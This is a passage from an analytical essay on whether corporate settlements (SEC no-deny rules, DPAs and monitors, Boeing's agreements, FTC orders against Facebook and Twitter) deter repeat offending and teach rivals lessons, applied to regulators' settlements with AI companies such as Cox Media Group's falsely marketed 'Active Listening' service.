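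The parties to a settlement can also try to limit the legal consequences of admitting facts. Eight of the 96 contained admissions "solely for the purpose of" proceedings involving the SEC, wording meant to keep private claimants from using the admissions. A later section proposes agreed technical findings as a settlement term, and those findings would need similar protection.

### Settling and then denying it

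Criminal settlements are much stricter about denial. In 2014 the investment bank Jefferies signed an NPA over misconduct on its mortgage-securities desk. It accepted that the statement of facts was "true and accurate" and promised not to contradict its acceptance of responsibility "in litigation or otherwise". DPAs normally contain a similar clause, and a company that breaks it risks prosecution on facts it has already accepted. But these are the facts a prosecutor needs, and they may concern the cover-up more than the failure. The driverless-car company Cruise, for example, accepted a statement about a misleading crash report.

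The SEC's ban on defendants denying its allegations was weak by comparison. If a defendant broke it, the SEC could only ask to reopen the case, and it knows of no instance in more than fifty years when it did so.

On 18 May 2026, in press release No. 2026-45, the SEC (2026) announced that it was dropping its ban on denials. As before, companies can settle without admitting anything, and the SEC can bargain for an admission. But a company that settles may now publicly deny the allegations, even if it signed a no-deny clause years ago, because the SEC won't enforce the old clauses. If there is a parallel criminal conviction or guilty plea, the SEC may still negotiate over denials to keep the two outcomes consistent. The following month, the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2026), dropped its own version of the ban, which dated from 1998.

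The SEC now thinks denials may do the public little harm. It points out that most federal agencies never had a rule against them. The Department of Justice has no general rule either, although prosecutors write a ban on denials into individual agreements, such as the one with Jefferies.

The argument against letting companies deny the allegations after they settle is that the SEC has given up its chance to prove them, so a company can contradict them at no risk. According to the National Law Review, a company can now announce that it did nothing wrong and paid only to avoid the cost of litigation, which may help it with investors and against private claimants. A rival that reads both the complaint and the denial might decide there is no fault to look for.

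But under the old rule, silence never meant that a company agreed. Rakoff, a critic of easy settlements, also objected to the ban because it gagged people whose guilt the SEC did not propose to prove. A clause that forbade even indirect denials could also have stopped a company from pointing out that a complaint misdescribed its software. The company can now publish a correction, and the SEC may answer it. The law firm Gibson Dunn asks in *Undeniably Deniable* whether SEC staff will feel a need to respond with comments that go beyond the settlement papers. Outsiders could learn more from such an exchange than from the settlement.

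Not every company will want to issue a denial. Winship and Robbennolt (2017) argue that denial is sometimes a bad choice for the defendant, especially after a guilty plea over the same conduct. A company that does deny has good reason to be vague. It reveals nothing by saying "We disagree with the SEC's characterisation", but "the fault was in how we split the documents, not in the model" would show the next claimant where to look. If companies are free to deny, they will probably issue many more vague denials than specific ones.

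## Whether companies that settle break the law again

The simplest test of specific deterrence is to count the companies that settled with prosecutors and then faced criminal enforcement again. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes lenient deals for companies, did this in 2019 using a register of corporate prosecutions that two universities maintain. It found 38 such companies, which together had signed 78 of the 535 DPAs and NPAs that the Department of Justice had entered since 1992. The bank Standard Chartered had signed five, and the artificial-joint maker Zimmer Biomet had signed four.

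Public Citizen doesn't say what share of settling companies signed a second agreement, but its figures allow an estimate. Its list of 38 companies should include every company with more than one agreement, so the other 457 agreements must have belonged to about as many companies. That makes roughly 495 companies, and the 38 are about 8 percent of them. Without the 81 Swiss banks that signed NPAs under a one-off tax programme, the share is about 9 percent.

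Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of the Department of Justice's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had settled with the department before. This figure counts cases, so a company that returns four times is counted four times, and we should expect the share of companies that return to be lower.

We can't tell whether 8 percent is high without knowing how often similar companies reoffend after other outcomes. DPAs and NPAs would look rather good if 15 percent of companies that plead guilty reoffended, but bad if only 3 percent did. Public Citizen concludes that these agreements don't prevent repeat offending, but its count has no comparison group, so it can show only that they don't always prevent it.

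Many of the companies could be on the list simply because they are large. Of the 38, 36 have appeared in the Forbes ranking of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. If each division had a 2 percent chance each year of committing a crime that prosecutors discover, a company with one division would have an 18 percent chance of at least one such crime in ten years. A company with twenty divisions would have a 98 percent chance, even with equally careful managers.

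A company that faces a second case after settling hasn't necessarily broken the law again. Investigations take years, so if a company settles in 2012 and prosecutors bring another case in 2015, that case may concern pre-settlement conduct that they discovered separately.

The count is more useful as evidence of what happens to companies that break their agreements. Public Citizen found only seven cases in which the department acted on a breach. The department extended the agreement in four and prosecuted in three. Twelve of the 38 companies faced new criminal enforcement before an earlier agreement expired, and another nine did within 18 months afterwards. The department penalised none of these 21 companies for a breach. Because of the timing problem, some may not have breached their agreements, but a company that signs a DPA today has reason to think that prosecution for a breach is unlikely.

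An earlier DPA may not add much to the punishment for a later crime either. US sentencing guidelines call for harsher punishment of repeat offenders but don't require courts to count a company's earlier DPAs and NPAs, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*. Byars wants the guidelines to require this.

### A crime rate that nobody measures

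A better test would start from the number of crimes that companies commit, which nobody knows. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, point out that US agencies publish detailed statistics on street crime but do not try to measure corporate crime. Researchers have to infer the amount of corporate crime from enforcement. If prosecutions of repeat offenders go up, companies may be offending more, or prosecutors may be looking harder.

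Lund and Sarin tried three substitutes for a crime rate:

- reports that financial institutions must file when they suspect a crime, limited to those that implicate the institution's own insiders;
- complaints from customers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau;
- tips from whistleblowers to the SEC.

All three rose during the 2010s. For most of that time, prosecutors charged fewer companies and individuals, while fines grew. Lund and Sarin take this as a sign that fines alone don't deter enough.

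They acknowledge other explanations. Banks had hired more compliance staff after the financial crisis, the complaints database was new, and whistleblowers were learning that they could collect up to 30 percent of what the SEC recovered. Their best reply is that mortgage complaints fell after mid-2016 while every other kind rose, which wouldn't have happened if customers had just been discovering the database. That's a fair point, but it only addresses the database explanation. They also mention that credit card complaints from Wells Fargo customers nearly doubled at the end of 2016, around the time of the bank's fake accounts scandal. But regulators had announced that scandal in September, so the customers may have been reacting to the news.

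In their data, companies that prosecutors charged more than once between 2001 and 2018 paid fines that were about twice as large as other offenders' but tiny relative to their own assets or workforce. Deterrence theory predicts more crime where fines are relatively small, but company size could also explain the pattern. A large company has more opportunities to offend, and any given fine is a smaller share of what it owns. Whether a fine deters depends on what the company gained from the offence, which these data don't include.

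### DPAs compared with guilty pleas

Two recent studies compare companies that got a DPA or NPA with companies that pleaded guilty, and they seem to disagree. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2025), in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, examined nearly 300 cases from 2000 to 2019 and found that companies with DPAs or NPAs were more likely to face new accusations than those that had pleaded guilty.

In *Crime and Punishment*, Shirley (2023) found fewer later prosecutions after DPAs and NPAs but more violations of regulations. The sample contained 212 settlements by listed US companies, 127 of them DPAs or NPAs and 85 guilty pleas. Shirley compared each company's yearly chance of misconduct before and after its first settlement, so fixed differences between companies don't affect the comparison. The analysis also allowed for changes that affected all the companies in a given year.

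The table gives the changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that chance could easily explain. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two kinds of settlement had the same effect.

| Yearly chance of | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime that led to federal prosecution | −14 | +2* | 4% |
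| The same, financial crimes only | −18 | −21* | 89% |
| An SEC accounting case | −8 | 0* | 12% |
| The same, financial crimes only | −10 | +8* | Under 1% |
| A regulatory violation | +7 | 0* | 12% |
| The same, financial crimes only | +9 | +15 | 31% |

The data don't establish Shirley's conclusion that companies with DPAs are more likely to break regulations than companies that plead guilty. The 7-point rise is only weakly significant, the gap between the two groups could well be due to chance, and among companies that settled financial crimes, the rise was larger after guilty pleas.

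The 14-point fall in prosecuted crime is stronger evidence, but part of it comes from the method. Shirley counts a year as criminal if prosecutors charged the company over conduct in that year. The years before a first settlement therefore include the crime being settled, so some fall afterwards is almost guaranteed. This would affect both groups equally if their crimes lasted equally long, but a bribery scheme may run for six years and an oil spill can be over in a day. Companies settled 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases with DPAs or NPAs, and 30 of the 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. Among financial crimes, where the two groups are more alike, the gap disappears, but that comparison is also weak because the whole sample has only 18 guilty pleas to financial crimes.

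The dates of the regulatory violations are also uncertain. The database Shirley used gives the year of each penalty but not the year of the violation, so Shirley assumed that each violation took place two years before the penalty. If the real delay was often longer, some of the violations counted as coming after the settlement happened before it.

Shirley's two main results could both be right, because federal crimes and regulatory violations are different kinds of misconduct. A company that settles a bribery case has to tighten its controls on payments to foreign officials, but those controls don't affect the wastewater from its factories. This difference may also explain the disagreement with De Franco, Small and Wahid.

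The companies with DPAs or NPAs were also larger, with average assets of about $75 billion, against $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Regulators have more misconduct to find at a larger company.

Prosecutors offer deferred prosecution agreements partly to protect employees and investors from the effects of a conviction, and the same concern may lead them to leave the company's next offence to a civil agency. The company would then count as a success in the data on prosecutions and as a repeat offender in the data on regulatory violations. Prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one form of settlement over another, so Shirley claims only to have found associations.

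Shirley also did not find that requiring a new or improved compliance programme, a compliance officer or an independent monitor in a DPA made a clear difference to later prosecutions.

### While the monitor is there

Monitors do seem to reduce more everyday violations, at least for a time. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, studied 193 DPAs and NPAs that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. About 72 percent of the monitors the researchers could identify were former prosecutors, and the average monitor stayed for 31 months.

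Gallo and colleagues measured later conduct using 8,820 violations from a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. More than 60 percent of the violations concerned employment or the environment. They compared companies with and without monitors before, during and after the agreement. While the monitor was on site, monitored companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than expected based on the companies without monitors. Afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant, and Gallo and colleagues conclude that the monitored companies returned to their earlier levels.

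They translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems too high. That is 18 to 25 percent of the average company's 46 violations, but those 46 cover the twenty years from 2000 to 2019. At that rate, a company would commit about six violations during an average monitorship of 31 months, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

A monitorship costs the company an estimated $30 million to $50 million, including the monitor's team, which is a lot for one or two violations unless they are serious.

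It is also uncertain whether violations returned to their earlier levels after the monitor left. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate for those years is still about 9 percent fewer violations, but it is so imprecise that the true reduction could be zero or as large as the one during the monitorship. It is therefore safer to conclude that the analysis detected no lasting effect than that there was none.

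Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, which is the main reason to doubt that the monitors caused the fall in violations. Companies that had reported their own wrongdoing were less likely to get a monitor. Companies with monitors had generally paid more, which suggests worse offences, and their agreements more often required changes to the board or a better compliance programme. Those changes might have reduced violations without a monitor.

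To address this, Gallo and colleagues matched companies on size, governance and the terms of the agreement, then again on the wording of the agreements, and on a measure of integrity taken from what managers said in calls with investors. The result held in these comparisons. They also calculated that an unmeasured difference between the companies could explain the result away only if it influenced the decision to impose a monitor at least twice as strongly as everything they had measured. It helps that the use of monitors varies partly with politics, because some administrations favor them and others don't.

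Another possibility is that regulators relax when they know a monitor is watching. Gallo and colleagues checked this with inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant drop. I would put less weight on this than they do because the estimated drop is about as large as the fall in violations. Among companies that the agency inspected at all, there were roughly 23 percent fewer inspections while the monitor was there, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Environmental cases make up only a quarter of the violations, so fewer inspections couldn't explain the whole fall in violations, but they could explain some of it.

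A monitor can also uncover violations. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) over securities fraud in 2005. Its monitor found unrelated antitrust violations, the chief executive lost his job, and the company pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government. If this happens often, monitors prevent more violations than the figures suggest, because some recorded violations would have gone undetected without a monitor.

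Gallo and colleagues found that managers' discussion of ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions rose by 24 to 28 percent during a monitorship, relative to companies without a monitor. They report that it fell back after the monitor left, but their estimate for the later years is slightly higher than the one for the monitorship, though less precise. The evidence that managers lost interest after the monitor left is therefore weak.

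The paper also reports losses beyond the fees. After the monitor left, companies applied for fewer patents, and the value of their patents was 56 percent lower than expected from the comparison group. The paper gives the drop in applications as 43 patents per company, although the underlying estimate looks more like 43 percent. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want. If they are real, an AI developer would have more to lose from a monitor than most companies, and more reason to bargain against one.

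### Boeing's two agreements

Boeing is one of the few companies that prosecutors have acted against for breaching a settlement. Its 2021 DPA over the 737 MAX came to $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the people who died, and $243.6 million was a fine. Prosecutors set the fine at their estimate of what Boeing had saved because airlines didn't have to train MAX pilots in simulators. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is sure it will have to pay. The compensation made the total cost much higher, though Boeing would probably have had to pay the airlines much of it anyway.

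The DPA didn't require a monitor. Prosecutors reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not been involved, so they let Boeing report on its own progress for three years. On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the plane left the factory. That May, the Department of Justice declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, but Boeing disputed this.

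This may not count as recidivism. Boeing's original offence was deceiving regulators, and the breach that prosecutors declared was a failure to run a proper anti-fraud programme. The missing bolts were a manufacturing failure. Boeing could have kept every promise in the DPA about honesty towards regulators and still left out the bolts. For anyone who hopes that settlements will make products safer, this is a more basic problem than weak enforcement, because the agreement dealt with the legal offence and the next danger came from manufacturing.

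In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty in a deal that would have required it to pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. The judge rejected the deal that December. One of his objections, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), was that one of its terms interfered with the court's responsibility to choose the monitor solely on merit.

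Boeing's non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 kept the compliance spending and the second fine, and added $444.5 million for the families. It replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant that Boeing would hire. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

The breach cost Boeing more than $1.1 billion. But Boeing ended up with no conviction and no monitor, even though prosecutors had accused it of breaking a DPA. Other companies can see that outcome as a warning or a reassurance, depending on whether they care more about the money or the conviction.

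### Facebook, Twitter and the FTC

Consent orders from the FTC are closer to the settlements that AI companies sign. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled without admitting this. It paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. The order became final in 2012 and required Facebook, for 20 years, to avoid misleading users about privacy, run a privacy programme, and have an outside assessor check it every two years.

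In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by, among other things, letting apps collect data about users' friends, the practice behind the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year, and to accept a stricter order. Its assessor's report for the two years to February 2017 had found that the privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had known since late 2015 that user data had reached Cambridge Analytica.

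In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of violating the stricter order too. Meta disputed this.

Twitter's first order followed two break-ins in 2009 in which hackers gained administrative control of the service. The order became final in 2011 and barred Twitter from misleading people about how it protected their private information. According to the FTC, Twitter began in 2013 to target advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given it to secure their accounts. More than 140 million users had provided such details. Twitter stopped in 2019 and paid $150 million in 2022.

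Neither order prevented a further violation, but each made it possible to fine the company for one. If the FTC can't fine a company for a first deception, most of an order's deterrent effect has to come from the threat of a fine for a second. Twitter paid about nine years after the practice began, and a penalty that distant may not worry the managers who decide on such a practice, because many of them will have left by then.

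We can't tell from these two cases how often companies break FTC orders. They are famous because the FTC caught the companies and the payments were large. Orders also make violations easier to punish, and easier to detect because the company has to keep records and report to the agency. A company under an order may therefore look worse than a rival that behaves the same way without one. Nobody knows what Facebook would have done between 2012 and 2019 without its order.

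### How AI settlements differ

No study has measured repeat offending after no-admit civil settlements with AI companies, and the research on DPAs is a poor substitute. A company with a no-admit consent order, unlike one with a DPA, has accepted no statement of facts and faces no deferred criminal charge. The studies by Gallo and colleagues and by Shirley covered only listed companies, most of them large, whereas many of the AI companies that regulators have pursued are small and private. The owners of a small company can close it and break the law again under a new name, which a study that tracks companies would not count as a repeat offence.

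It is also too early to check whether AI companies that settle break the law again. Shirley estimates that two to four years usually pass between the end of an offence and the punishment for it. An AI company that settled in 2025 and broke the law again within months might not show up in any database until 2028 or later.

Even then, the small number of cases will be a problem. Suppose researchers compared 40 AI companies that had settled with 40 similar ones that regulators had investigated and let go. If four of the first group and eight of the second broke the law again, settling would appear to halve the risk, but a difference of that size between such small groups could easily arise by chance.

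Penalty databases would omit some failures. If a chatbot keeps giving dangerous advice after a settlement and no agency brings a case, the database will show no new violation. A company that has repaired its software can still add a violation to its record by missing a reporting deadline. A record of later violations therefore measures whether regulators found the company breaking the law, which can differ from whether anyone fixed the fault in its AI product.

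## Whether other companies learn from an enforcement case

In April 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. OSHA's press release suggested that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers and listed the violations, including missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

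A manager at another plant nearby might have read this and worried about being next, or might have gone to check the wiring.

### A press release for every large fine

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of US workplaces in a year, so the effect of enforcement depends largely on how a case affects companies that no inspector has visited. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule to measure how publicity about one workplace affects its neighbours.

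Comparing the neighbours of publicised workplaces with everybody else's would be misleading, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders and bad workplaces may cluster. But a workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine. Inspectors calculate fines from the employer's size, the number of workers exposed and the likelihood of a severe accident, and OSHA officials said that the cutoff plays no part. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so companies had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Johnson's 2017 working paper also shows that fines did not pile up on one side of the cutoff, as they would have if anyone had been nudging them across it. Whether a fine near the cutoff fell above or below it was therefore close to chance.

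Johnson then looked at inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 percent. Serious accidents also became less common. Johnson counted violations only from inspections that were not triggered by an accident or complaint at the site, because publicity might have led more workers to complain and so changed which sites OSHA visited.

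The 73 percent is an indirect estimate, because regional offices often ignored the rule. A fine just over the cutoff was only 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to lead to a press release than one just under it. The neighbours of companies fined just over and just under the cutoff must therefore have differed by roughly 20 percent. Scaling up that difference to estimate the effect of an actual press release gives the 73 percent. This is standard practice, but it also scales up the uncertainty.

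Johnson also calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. This figure covers a wider area, with a radius of 50 kilometres. After a press release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within that area, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). Johnson (2022) estimates that workplaces there improve about 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one, which gives a total of a little over 200. The working paper put the number at 40 or more, so the result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

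The neighbours improved only where workers were in a position to use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Johnson compared areas with strong and weak labour unions. Employers improved substantially where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one, and didn't improve at all where unions were weak. Managers in both kinds of area could read the same lists of violations, so if they had been learning what to fix, we would expect improvement in both. Customers can punish a company too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA's press release.

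The study is good evidence of general deterrence but shows no sign of technical learning. It was a weak test of technical learning, though, because most managers already know what a guardrail is for. AI failures are often less familiar, so rivals might learn something new from a good explanation of one.

The deterrent effect may not carry over to AI very well. There are few large AI developers, and they would hear about a big case without local newspaper coverage. But the people harmed by a faulty chatbot are mostly its users, who can't bargain with the developer as a workforce can. Engineers at AI companies can bargain, since they are scarce and can leave, but it's unclear whether they would do so because of a rival's settlement. The neighbouring workplaces in Johnson's study may have more in common with the many ordinary businesses that buy AI tools for hiring or customer service. Even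 so, OSHA's routine inspections gave those workplaces a reason to think they could be next, and gave Johnson the data. No agency routinely inspects AI products, so the threat is weaker and nobody could repeat the study.

### What compliance managers remember

For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in the second half of 2000. They then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and areas and interviewed the person responsible for environmental compliance at each one.

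Only 42 percent of survey respondents recognised the leading case in their own industry. But 89 percent could recall a fine against another company, and 63 percent said hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their company to act.

| Action after hearing of a penalty at another company | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Reviewed existing environmental programmes | 57% |
| Changed management plans | 35% |
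| Changed monitoring or record-keeping | 35% |
| Put in new equipment | 32% |
| Changed employee training | 27% |
| Changed the physical plant in some other way | 23% |

Fear of fines doesn't explain these answers very well. Managers who saw a higher chance of detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted. Most managers who guessed the fine in their industry's leading case guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. The managers who had acted tended to be those who could describe particular cases. Thornton and colleagues conclude that, for most companies, another company's penalty mainly reminds them to check that their own routines are working and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught.

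A reminder is closer to learning than fear is, because it prompts the manager to check their own operations. Among those who could describe a case, 97 percent remembered the offence and only 83 percent the penalty. But what they remembered was often thin. One manager's account, "Dumping in the creek. It killed bunches of fish," would not help anyone find a faulty valve.

One of the eight cases included a technical fact that other companies could use. A chemical plant in Kentucky had stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with cast iron pipes instead of steel ones, and hadn't inspected them. The iron corroded, and the escaping acid formed a cloud that forced a thousand people to evacuate. Of the Kentucky chemical companies in the survey, 93 percent had acted on some enforcement case, and 75 percent had changed their monitoring, more than twice the overall share. This is at most a hint that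 companies respond more when they know the cause, because the group had only 29 companies and the question covered any penalty they had ever heard about.

All these figures rely on managers' own accounts. Thornton and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of companies responded to the leading case itself. They also warn that individual penalties may matter more when a regulatory programme is young, and that their survey took place after more than 25 years of serious environmental enforcement. AI enforcement is young, so the survey may understate how much early AI cases matter.

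Smaller AI cases may get little publicity. In a sample of 40 EPA press releases, only ten got wide media coverage, which apparently required a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months. Any case against a leading AI developer would probably make the news, but small companies that sell tools like Air AI's could easily miss a settlement like that company's, with its $50,000 payment.

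### Fines, orders and paper mills

Large US paper mills have to report their water pollution every month, so researchers can track violations without relying on inspections or managers' memories. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. It found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

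The mills could have responded by falsifying their reports instead of polluting less. To check this, Shimshack and Ward looked at the months after a fine and compared compliance when an inspector was present with compliance when none was. They found no significant difference.

Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation, since a fine shows every mill in the state that its regulator is willing to impose one. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which a mild first settlement led AI developers to expect mild treatment. The effect is also almost entirely deterrence. Shimshack and Ward treat most violations as the result of a mill's choices about production, maintenance and attention, so a mill that reads about a neighbour's fine learns what the regulator will do but very little about managing wastewater.

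Formal orders without a fine, a group that included consent orders, had no detectable effect. That result may be too pessimistic a guide to AI cases, in which the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. A state that could have fined a mill but chose to issue an order may have looked lenient, while an AI company may know that an order was the most the FTC could get. The result for fines may be too optimistic a guide. A mill filed monthly reports and could expect about one inspection a year, so it had good reason to think the regulator would notice its next violation. An AI company has much less reason to expect a regulator to notice a fault that no outsider has found.

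### What the research adds up to

Sanctions look less effective when researchers pool all the available studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, found 265 eligible studies. Punitive sanctions had no statistically significant effect on average, whether the studies measured offending by individuals, by companies or across geographic areas.

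Only combinations of different types of measure, such as sanctions together with inspections, had a consistent deterrent effect, and it was small. For companies, the average correlation was 0.114, which corresponds to little more than 1 percent of the variation in offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reached much the same conclusion from 58 studies. It suggests that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational component could have a substantial effect on companies, but that a mixture of measures would probably have the largest effect.

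The evidence in the Campbell review is too limited to show that punishment doesn't work. Most of its averages came from fewer than ten studies, and most of the studies compared companies at a single point in time. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, so the companies with the most sanctions in such a comparison may also have the most violations, even if every sanction reduced violations.

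Other weaknesses in the evidence probably make deterrence look stronger than it is. Studies of punitive sanctions that didn't control for other differences between companies found larger effects, as did most of the older studies. Some researchers used official records, while others asked people whether they would break the law in an imagined situation. The averages also combine the effect on the punished company with the effect on everyone else, and only the effect on everyone else matters here. The evidence for combined measures has similar problems, and it comes from five studies of individuals and six of companies, which is too few to show which combination works. All of them collected data at a single point in time.

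Johnson's result and the paper mill result are more convincing because of their methods, and they don't really conflict with the reviews. In both settings the regulator already had specific rules, regular inspections and the power to fine, and OSHA added publicity. A typical AI settlement comes with a press release and perhaps a payment, but no inspectors visit the company's rivals. The weak average effect of sanctions alone is therefore probably a better guide for AI than the 73 percent figure.

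### Rockets, transplants and coal mines

None of this research directly tests whether companies learned why something had failed. Researchers who study organisations have examined that question more closely, mostly by looking at accidents rather than legal cases.

Madsen and Desai (2010) report in *Failing to Learn?*, a study of orbital rocket launches, that organisations learn from the failures of others as well as their own. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimate that after a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

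Launch failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to a University of Colorado Denver release, so rivals can study them. Organisations are worse at learning from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA investigated only minimally because the mission succeeded. The same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia the following year and killed seven astronauts. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

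The statistical evidence for learning is less reliable than it looks. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Bennett and Snyder criticise a common method in this field and name the rocket study among those that use it. The method predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder tried it on random data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. The method still tended to show strong, statistically significant learning from failure.

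For example, an organisation that has failed twice keeps a failure total of two through every later success, until it fails a third time. That failure always comes at the end of the run, when the success total is highest. The method therefore links past successes with failure and, to balance this, past failures with success.

Bennett and Snyder then applied a better method to more than 110,000 US liver transplants. They found no sign that a hospital did better after a patient had died within a day of surgery, and if anything the next patient was more likely to die. They don't claim to have refuted the rocket study, because its extra controls may have reduced the problem, but the 89 percent figure is hard to rely on. The transplant result also gives reason to doubt second-hand learning, since a hospital has complete access to its own failures and a company reading about a rival's settlement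 has only a few paragraphs to learn from.

Research on coal mining suggests that any lessons may not last. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asks whether US mining companies learn from disasters, including those at other organisations. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster* (2009) reports the study's main result, that a fatal accident cuts the likelihood of another by about 85 percent, but the effect fades and is gone after five years. We can't tell from this how much of the improvement was learning. Miners and managers may have been frightened at first and then relaxed, or people who remembered the accident may have left.

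Outsiders can also draw the wrong lesson because the companies they see are unrepresentative. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that people who study existing organisations see too few failures, since many failed organisations no longer exist.

Suppose 100 AI start-ups skip outside safety testing and launch early. Twenty do very well and 80 collapse. Another 100 pay for testing, and 15 of them do very well, 60 survive modestly and 25 collapse. Skipping testing more than tripled the chance of collapse, but anyone who looks only at the survivors will find that every company that skipped it is a great success, compared with one in five of those that tested. Published settlements could correct this picture a little by putting some failures on record, but they don't show how many other companies did the same thing and got away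 with it, or failed without attracting a regulator.

### When lessons travel

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, reviews this research under the three conditions in its title. Rocket builders plausibly met all three. They could see that a rival's launch had failed, they had their own expensive rockets to protect, and they employed engineers who could check for the same weakness.

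AI developers have the engineers to learn from another company's failure, and they have a motive when the fault is in a widely used technique. They usually lack the opportunity, though, because users can see that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not why. A rocket explosion doesn't reveal its cause either, but the launch company has to find the cause before it can safely fly again. An AI company can often block the dangerous answer and keep selling the product without finding the cause. If nobody investigates further, other developers can't learn what went wrong.

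A company that has settled may press its rivals to adopt the same terms, as Meta has done. But the rivals can copy a safeguard without learning what went wrong or whether the safeguard works.

Because AI develops quickly, some lessons from a settlement go out of date sooner than others. A settlement, like a verdict, may come after the company has replaced the model involved, and a warning about that model's quirks would then be useless. The pharmacy chain's account of its split dose tables would stay useful as long as anyone divides documents that way. Settlements that describe a method of building or testing a product should stay useful longer than those that describe only its bad answers.

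Companies may also need someone to make them pay attention. In *No Firm Is an Island*, Madsen and Desai (2018) studied large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011, along with organisations that oversee the whole industry, such as regulators. These organisations draw their own lessons from a crash and press airlines to act on them. How strongly and actively they monitored airlines influenced how fast the airlines learned from failure.

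The airline result is probably the most relevant to AI, because it concerns complicated technology and accidents whose causes aren't obvious at first. But after one crash, an aviation regulator can identify a dangerous part, order every airline to inspect it, and check that they have. A settlement with one AI company usually doesn't give the regulator power to make a rival look for the same fault.

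## What regulators' AI settlements have put on the record

A company that wants to understand a rival's settlement usually has only the published documents to learn from. In an FTC case these are mainly the complaint and the order, and the complaint contains almost all the technical detail.

### AI that did not exist

In 2023 Cox Media Group began selling small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. The company said the service used AI to find likely buyers by analysing conversations overheard by phones, televisions and smart speakers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service used no voice data, and Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers at a large markup.

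Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two small firms that had worked on the service agreed to pay $25,000 each. None of the three admitted wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), and the orders became final in August 2026.

The complaint explains fully what happened, but an engineer can't learn much from it because no AI failed. A buyer can learn a bit more. Cox's salespeople made the service sound credible by naming Amazon, Google and Samsung as sources and claiming that voice made up 40 to 50 percent of the behaviour they tracked. But a customer could have caught the problem by checking where the people on its list lived, because businesses that had paid to reach people near Orlando got names from all over the country.

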